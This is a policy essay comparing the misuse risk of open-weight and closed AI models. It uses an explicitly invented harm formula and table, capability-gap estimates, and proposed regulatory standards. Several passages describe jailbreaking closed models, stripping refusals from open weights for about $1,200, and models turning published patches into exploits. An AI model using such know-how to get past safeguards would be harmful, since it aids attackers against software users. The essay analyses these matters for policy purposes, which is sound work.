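N is the number of people who want to misuse the model, and s is the share of them who are able and willing to get past its safeguards. The provider stops a share d of those people, for example by banning them before they finish. Each of the rest adds harm u beyond what they could have done with other tools, where u is 1 if the attack would have been impossible without the model and 0 if another tool would have worked just as well.

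The numbers in this table are invented. H is in successful attacks a year.

| Release | N | s | d | u | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended closed model | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 25 |
| Poorly defended closed model | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 1 | 315 |
| Equally capable open model | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| Open model well behind the frontier | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 40 |

For the open models, s is below 1 because some people can't run a large model or don't bother to try, and d is 0 because no provider monitors their use.

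The well-defended model leads to 375 fewer attacks than publishing the weights of an equally capable model would, even though 50 people get past its safeguards. Critics could truthfully say that attackers regularly break it. The mistake in the double-standard objection is to treat those 50 people as proof that the safeguards are worthless.

The objection is much stronger against the poorly defended model, which causes 79 per cent as much harm as the equally capable open one. A rule that approved the poorly defended model and blocked the open one would prevent 85 attacks a year but allow 315.

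Capability can matter more than openness. The trailing open model adds about an eighth as much harm as the poorly defended closed model, even though anyone can remove its refusals and nobody can ban its users. With these values of s and d, an open model adds less harm than the poorly defended closed model if u is below about 0.79, and less than the well-defended one only if u is below about 0.06.

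Because u depends on what is already available, small additions can accumulate. Ten open models, each slightly better than the last and each adding 40 attacks a year, together add 400 a year. Releasing a model as capable as the tenth in one step would add the same number, although a gradual increase gives defenders longer to adapt.

### Why attackers go to the weakest model

The table treats each model as if no other were equally capable, but attackers can choose among several. FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so overall safety depends heavily on the available capable model with the weakest safeguards.

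Suppose the two closed models in the table are on sale together. Attackers who fail against the well-defended one move to the other, so there are about 315 attacks a year. Publishing the equally capable open model adds about 85. If every closed model were well defended, the same open release would raise the total from 25 to 400. So the better a closed company's safeguards are, the stronger the case for restricting its open competitors.

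Once the open model is released, u falls towards zero for every other model of the same ability. Closed companies' safeguards then prevent little, however good they are, because the people they turn away can use the open model instead. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applies this reasoning to the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos. It agrees with a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that organisations must prepare for attackers with these abilities. But the dispute becomes moot only when an open model can do what Mythos can, and until then restricting Mythos still keeps some abilities from attackers.

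Switching also takes some effort. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to sell access to near-frontier open models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Their customers would then need no hardware and little skill, which would raise s. Cheaper models also raise s. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, estimates that the hardware for running GLM-5.3-flash, a faster and cheaper version of GLM-5.3, costs about $5,000 to $15,000.

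Other attackers may have little reason to switch. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026), Sanabria wrote that opportunistic criminals want easy money and can still get it from software flaws that are years old. Sanabria had seen no increase in their use of previously unknown flaws. For these criminals, a model that finds new flaws adds little, so u is low whether the model is open or closed. But Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them.

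### How far behind open models are

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

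One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it would have been of limited use to someone who couldn't continue without it. AISI's networks had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than a well-run company's network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a patient attacker might do better.

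In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind this estimate. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI and Epoch tested different models in different ways, so their estimates don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

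The gap looks smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a public closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but this method adds a day to the gap every day until someone publishes a better open model. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months from January to May, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about three months from October 2025. These figures show no clear trend.

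The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Results also vary widely between hacking tests. According to figures that jyn collected, GLM-5.3 reproduced 84.5 per cent of known flaws on one benchmark, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, which measures whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 and GPT-6 Astra 100. An attacker who needs a working attack is therefore further from the frontier than one who only needs to reproduce a flaw.

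There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

These estimates don't exactly measure the time defenders have, which starts when they get access to a new ability, sometimes before the public does, and ends when attackers can get it with few obstacles. A closed model with weak safeguards can also end that time, just as an open model can. If a company released a model as capable as Mythos and as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, defenders would gain little from the months that open models still needed to catch up.

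### Using the time to repair software

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a period. In April 2026, instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic gave it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Just Security, there were 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 further organisations. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI ran a similar programme. Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone about five months after the project began.

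Fixing flaws before attackers get a model that can find them can reduce harm permanently. Suppose 400 attacks a year would depend on flaws that a new model can find. If defenders fix 80 per cent of those flaws before attackers get such a model, u falls from 1 to 0.2 and the number of attacks falls from 400 to 80 a year. But if only half the fixes reach the computers that need them, u is 0.6 and 240 attacks a year remain.

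Installing the fixes is the harder part. jyn writes that critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid an outage, and that a repaired version of Linux doesn't help a power grid running Windows Server 2012. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic expected that securing critical infrastructure might take years. A lead of several months is enough for the makers of major browsers and operating systems, but probably not for a small hospital or water company.

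Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this with Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome, although better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. As defenders find more flaws with AI, they publish more fixes, so it matters more how quickly users get them.

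It is still unclear how much harm follows when the time runs out. Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some called Black October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stands by the claim, but Lambert is nervous about it and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive period of repairs ahead. Lambert points out that an attacker who has found a flaw in Firefox must still get people to visit a harmful page.

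Other tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 gives attackers only partial help. The security firm Irregular ran it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better. These results make a u of zero for GLM-5.3 implausible, but they don't show how many real attacks it makes possible.

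### Why the same months are worth less in biology

A software company can patch millions of computers in a day. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer, as Amodei points out. A few months might be enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders or improve disease monitoring, but most people would be as vulnerable as before.

However, open developers can extend the delay more easily in biology than in hacking. If a developer leaves dangerous biology material out of the training data, u falls for its model, which may stay years behind in biology while keeping up in other subjects. The delay lasts until another developer publishes an equally capable model without this filtering.

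Physical obstacles may also leave time to react. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander notes that the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia killed a median of zero people. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread between people well enough for a small attack to grow. Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. On this view, an attack that kills two people instead of one would alarm governments before a much worse one became possible.

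But bioterrorism is so rare that this warning might not come in time. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking should be enough to alarm people. The second reply is weaker, since a government frightened by hacking might concentrate on hacking. The median is also limited comfort, because the danger lies in the rare, atypical attack.

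### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats all attackers as alike, although a modest obstacle may barely deter the most dangerous ones. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 attackers are amateurs and ten are experts who each do 100 times as much harm. If safeguards stop 90 per cent of the amateurs and 20 per cent of the experts, they stop 89 per cent of attackers but prevent only 55 per cent of the harm. A regulator should therefore estimate s separately for each group. Experts can also do more without AI, though, so their u may be lower. A government's hackers, for example, might gain little from a model that would help an amateur a great deal.

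An average can also mislead when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose ten people a year try to cause a pandemic and, far too pessimistically, that anyone who gets a model's full help succeeds. With the table's values of s and d, the chance of at least one success in a year is 22 per cent for the well-defended closed model, 98 per cent for the poorly defended one and over 99 per cent for the equally capable open one. In this example, only strong safeguards reduce the risk much.

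If only one person in a hundred who got full help could carry out the attack, the yearly chances would be about 0.25, 3.1 and 3.9 per cent. In that case, the poorly defended model reduces risk by a small but real amount. Partial protection therefore loses most of its value when many capable people keep trying, but keeps it when successful attacks would be very rare anyway. People who disagree about bioterrorism often disagree about which of these situations the world is in.

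Nobody has measured s or d well. FAR.AI's cost figures show how expensive a jailbreak is to find, but not how many people would pay for one, and companies' threat reports leave out everyone the companies missed. For a well-defended closed model, s could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.2 and d from 0.1 to 0.8, so H would be between 4 and 180. That whole range is below the 400 for an equally capable open model, so it is much more certain that H is lower for the closed model than how much lower it is. N is just as uncertain, but it cancels out when a regulator compares two releases that attract the same attackers.

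The two shares also depend on each other. People skilled enough to get past a classifier are probably better than average at hiding from investigators, so a provider that bans half of the misusers it knows about may stop far fewer than half of those with a good jailbreak. Multiplying separately measured values of s and d would then make the service look safer than it is.

Finally, H leaves out the benefits of openness, some of which also concern security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched a programme in which volunteers who maintain open-source software can have a GLM model search their code for bugs. If the trailing open model in the table helped defenders prevent 60 attacks a year that they couldn't otherwise have stopped, publishing it would reduce the total by 20. The equally capable open model would have to help them prevent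 more than 400 to reduce the total, which is much harder to argue.

Open models have other benefits that can't be measured in attacks. Besides privacy and research access, AISI mentions a dependable model that no provider can change or withdraw. Alexander values the independence of people who own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. Open models are also cheap. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models reliably solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Attackers pay the lower price too, which the formula also leaves out because it counts attackers but not how many attacks each can afford.

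## What equal treatment would require

Calling a rule a double standard implies that some single standard would be fair. Regulators have at least four to choose from, and a model that passes one can fail another. They could run the same attacks on every model, or run whatever attacks each kind of release makes possible. They could also set one limit on the harm expected with all safeguards in place, or count only the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it.

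### The same attacks for every model

FAR.AI published a rule of this kind, the Minimal Standard, with its leaderboard. Under this rule, no known or easily found version of a set of common jailbreaks may reliably get a leading model to give real help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues treat a failure as proof that a model lacks defences that several competitors already use, but they don't treat a pass as proof of security. The rule counts against closed models such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

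All the attacks in the standard are inputs a user can send to a model, and none changes its weights. An open model's result therefore depends on which safeguards the tester runs with it. The main defence Timm and colleagues recommend is screening a model's inputs, reasoning and outputs. A developer could pass by running its open model behind good filters, then publish the weights to people who run the model without them.

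The tester could attack the weights alone instead, but equal treatment would then require removing the filters from closed models too. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail such a test, since the best jailbreak OpenAI found barely reduced the model's success at hacking tasks when blocking was off. The test would also evaluate closed models in a form that isn't sold.

The level of protection is also based on what leading closed companies already do, which shows only that a developer running its own service can meet the standard. AI Frontiers made the same complaint about legal standards of reasonable care.

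### Attacks that match the release

A tester could attack each model in every way its release makes possible. For a closed model, that means jailbreaks, multiple accounts, stolen keys and any fine-tuning service the company sells. For an open-weight model, it also means changing the weights. The EU Code gives some support to this approach, since it mentions both jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks and ties safeguards to release strategy.

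Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, consider it necessary to test a model after hostile fine-tuning before releasing it openly. They would judge a closed model as its customers receive it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open one by the greatest capability a well-resourced group could get from its weights. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability, because more people can modify it and nobody oversees its use.

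If testers have already measured a model's danger after fine-tuning, lowering the threshold because people can fine-tune it counts the same danger twice. A lower threshold is easier to justify on the grounds that developers can't monitor or ban people who run the model themselves.

A rule can be neutral even if only closed developers can meet it, though open developers may object that it isn't. Suppose a city requires every building to let its occupants escape a fire within three minutes. This is harder for towers than for bungalows, and some towers won't be built, but the rule isn't biased against towers, because people on the thirtieth floor are in more danger. Requiring every bedroom to have a ground-level window would be biased, since a tower can be safe without one.

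A requirement to monitor accounts is like the window rule, because it prescribes a method that open developers can't use. A requirement that likely attackers get no dangerous help is like the three-minute rule. Open developers can meet it for biology by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, or for any subject by showing that the model's risk is tolerable without its refusals. For a model that is very good at hacking, they may have no way to meet it. In that case, the requirement amounts to a ban on open release above a certain level of ability, and a regulator should defend it as a ban rather than present it as a test anyone could pass.

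The rule must also specify how strong an attacker to test against. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. The last group could teach a model almost anything, so no open model would pass a test against it. Equal treatment would mean testing open and closed models against attackers with the same money, time and skill.

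Even testing both models with the same attack budget can give misleading results. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, so with a $1,000 limit it might pass, while Grok 4.5 would fail. But if 1,000 people use the same altered copy of GLM-5.3, the cost falls to $1.20 each, and no patch can stop them. The test should therefore count how many people can use a successful attack, and for how long.

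### One ceiling on residual risk

A regulator could accept any release, regardless of method, as long as the harm expected after all safeguards stayed below a fixed level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge residual risk against set criteria, whereas AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds and, increasingly, on marginal risk.

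In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) show how such a ceiling might work for hacking. They estimate the yearly harm a model would add if anyone could use it through a public API, then multiply that estimate by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public API, less than 1 if only vetted users get access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights. The same model could therefore exceed the ceiling if its weights were released but stay under it if access were limited to vetted users.

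On their central figures, exposure to a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to fall to roughly 1.5 per cent of the public API level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. These figures imply about $67 billion a year in added harm at the public API level. Most closed models are on general sale, so a rule based on these figures could be almost as hard on companies with closed models as on those with open ones.

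The figures are weak, however. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and say nobody should use them to decide releases. They also compared a yearly total with the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic incident, which concerns a single event.

Better data might not settle close cases either. The well-defended closed model discussed above had a plausible range of 4 to 180 attacks a year, so a regulator with a ceiling of 50 couldn't tell whether it passed. The outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. If developers must prove that they are below the ceiling, a closed company would need to let outsiders check how often people evade its monitoring, return after bans or use stolen accounts. Anterola and colleagues list similar evidence for auditors to collect. Defenders of open weights could reasonably insist on these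 checks, because otherwise closed companies get credit for protection that nobody has verified.

### Judging what each release adds

Many defenders of open weights prefer to judge releases by marginal risk. The fullest method is in Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For each kind of misuse, it asks an analyst to:

1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
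2. establish how much of this misuse happens without open models;
3. establish how well existing defences deal with it;
4. look for evidence that open models add to it;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

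The fourth step includes much of the double-standard objection. Kapoor and colleagues write that an analyst can compare open release with closed release of the same model, but shouldn't assume that the closed version is safe. In the invented example earlier, publishing a model's weights adds 375 attacks a year if the company would otherwise have protected the model well, and 85 if it would have protected it badly.

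Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the method as a complete rule for releases. It can't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

The US government took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA assessed the risks specific to open weights separately from those of AI in general. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of these weights. NTIA called for monitoring instead. Its conclusion depended on what models and defences could do in July 2024. Open models have since become able to build working exploits, but people still cite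 the report against restrictions.

### How the baseline creeps upward

If regulators compare each release with the models already available, every release makes the next one easier to justify. A limit of 50 added attacks a year per release would block a model that adds 400, but allow ten models that add 40 each. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, points out that developers can stay within such a limit by taking smaller steps, and that the total rises faster with more developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent a month, the risk more than triples in a year.

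The problem affects closed models too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections once a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. A single careless release, open or closed, could therefore lead other companies to lower their standards.

Companies also don't always say what they are comparing a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they mean a world without modern AI or one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A model that looks harmless next to those existing models could look alarming when compared with a world without modern AI.

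*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially firm about open weights. It says developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one, because they can't withdraw either release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

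A regulator could reduce both problems by tracking both the total harm from all available models, compared with its level on a fixed date, and the harm that a new release adds. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) similarly states that regulators or companies must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely. If the total got too high because of models that nobody can recall, the government would need to improve defences, for example by screening DNA orders or repairing software faster.

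### Four releases under the four rules

The table applies each rule to the four invented releases from the earlier calculation. For the fixed attacks, testers target closed services with their filters on and open models without filters. The residual-risk column assumes that the yearly figures measure harm against a fixed baseline. The marginal-risk column assumes that an open model as capable as the best of the four is already in circulation.

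| Release | Attacks a year | Same fixed attacks | Attacks the release permits | Residual risk below 50 | Marginal risk below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended closed model | 25 | Pass | Pass, unless the attacker is an expert | Pass | Pass |
| Poorly defended closed model | 315 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Equally capable open model | 400 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Open model well behind the frontier | 40 | Fail | Fail on safeguards, but may pass on danger | Pass | Pass |

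The fixed-attack test is clearly unfair in one case. It blocks the trailing open model, which adds 40 attacks a year, because it measures whether the model refuses, not what the model can do. The objection is right about this case, but the remedy is to exempt weak models or measure harm directly, not to let the poorly defended closed model stay on sale.

Choosing attacks to match how a model is released solves this only if the test measures how dangerous the model is after someone modifies it. If the rule requires the safeguards to survive, the trailing model still fails. Under this rule, the objection supports testing closed-model companies just as thoroughly, including their fine-tuning services and ability to detect people with many accounts.

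The ceiling on residual risk doesn't favour either kind of release, since one open and one closed model fall within it and one of each exceeds it. In this case, someone who objects to double standards should want stricter treatment of the poorly defended closed model.

Only the marginal rule gives much support to repeal. Once an equally capable open model is available, requiring safeguards on another one achieves little. But the same is true of closed models, so the argument would also exempt closed companies from maintaining filters for those abilities. The argument no longer holds once someone develops a more capable model. The first open model with those abilities would add 400 attacks and fail the rule.

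### Capability thresholds and small developers

Applying any of these rules to every model would be wasteful. Anterola and colleagues suggest requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 did this. GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. GLM-5.2 would probably have been exempt because it completed only part of AISI's 32-step attack.

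The proposal would apply the threshold only when the lower end of a statistical confidence interval is above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the chosen method, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero, so a regulator would need to require several successes.

Anthropic's proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would cover developers based on their size. It would apply to those that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it.

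A government agency could seek fines or a block on further releases if a company skipped these steps or if its models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. This second condition in effect limits the risk that can remain after safeguards are applied. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, as one protection against abuse of the agency's power. Closed companies would get credit for filters and monitoring, but evaluators could question them about those safeguards and publish their disagreements. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use, though not downloaded copies.

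The financial thresholds exempt small developers whether or not their models are dangerous. A small company that published the equally capable open model in the table would be exempt, even though the release would cause 400 attacks a year. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. In July, Amodei described the exemption as one for "less capable models, such as those from startups and academia", which assumes small organisations will keep making weaker models.

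Mishcon de Reya calls a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers the right structure, but says AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. It adds that a wealthy laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. AI Frontiers warns of a "regulatory cliff", where an open developer that crosses an arbitrary threshold suddenly faces uncertain liability. A regulator could make the change more gradual by starting with testing and disclosure, then requiring a set level of protection only for more dangerous models.

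David Sacks, the White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks also warned that such rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios. The financial thresholds partly address this concern by exempting new competitors, but they don't help a large open-weight developer competing with Anthropic.

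### Open releases from other countries

A national rule can treat all developers equally and still fail to reach the open models that matter most. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments should handle the risk from Chinese models the same way as the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. A government can enforce this against companies that host or sell a model in its territory, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights elsewhere or an attacker from downloading them. Export controls have the same limit. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For Amodei, those chokepoints include advanced chips, which developers need to train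 the next model.

The value of a national rule therefore depends on how soon an equally capable model is published abroad. Suppose a country blocks an open model that would lead to 400 attacks a year, and a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent six months later. The rule prevents about 200 attacks and gives defenders six more months to prepare, but it prevents almost no attacks after that, and domestic developers lose customers to the foreign competitor. If the foreign model is already available, domestic developers still lose customers and the country gains almost nothing.

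A country that judges models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what is already available, effectively lets the least careful foreign developer set its baseline. A fixed ceiling on risk avoids this problem, but it keeps blocking domestic models even when equivalents are freely available and the block is no longer useful. A government could combine the two by enforcing the ceiling on models that would be the first with some dangerous ability, then easing it for domestic developers once an equivalent is freely available.

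Amodei's answer is global testing. In the July statement that Anthropic published, he argued that limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. The framework by Tse and colleagues is modest evidence that some Chinese developers would accept the principle. Under it, developers should suspend an open release that crosses the framework's most serious danger lines, and restrict or stage one whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards. But the framework is voluntary, so a competitor that ignores it can still publish a model that Z.ai would hold back.
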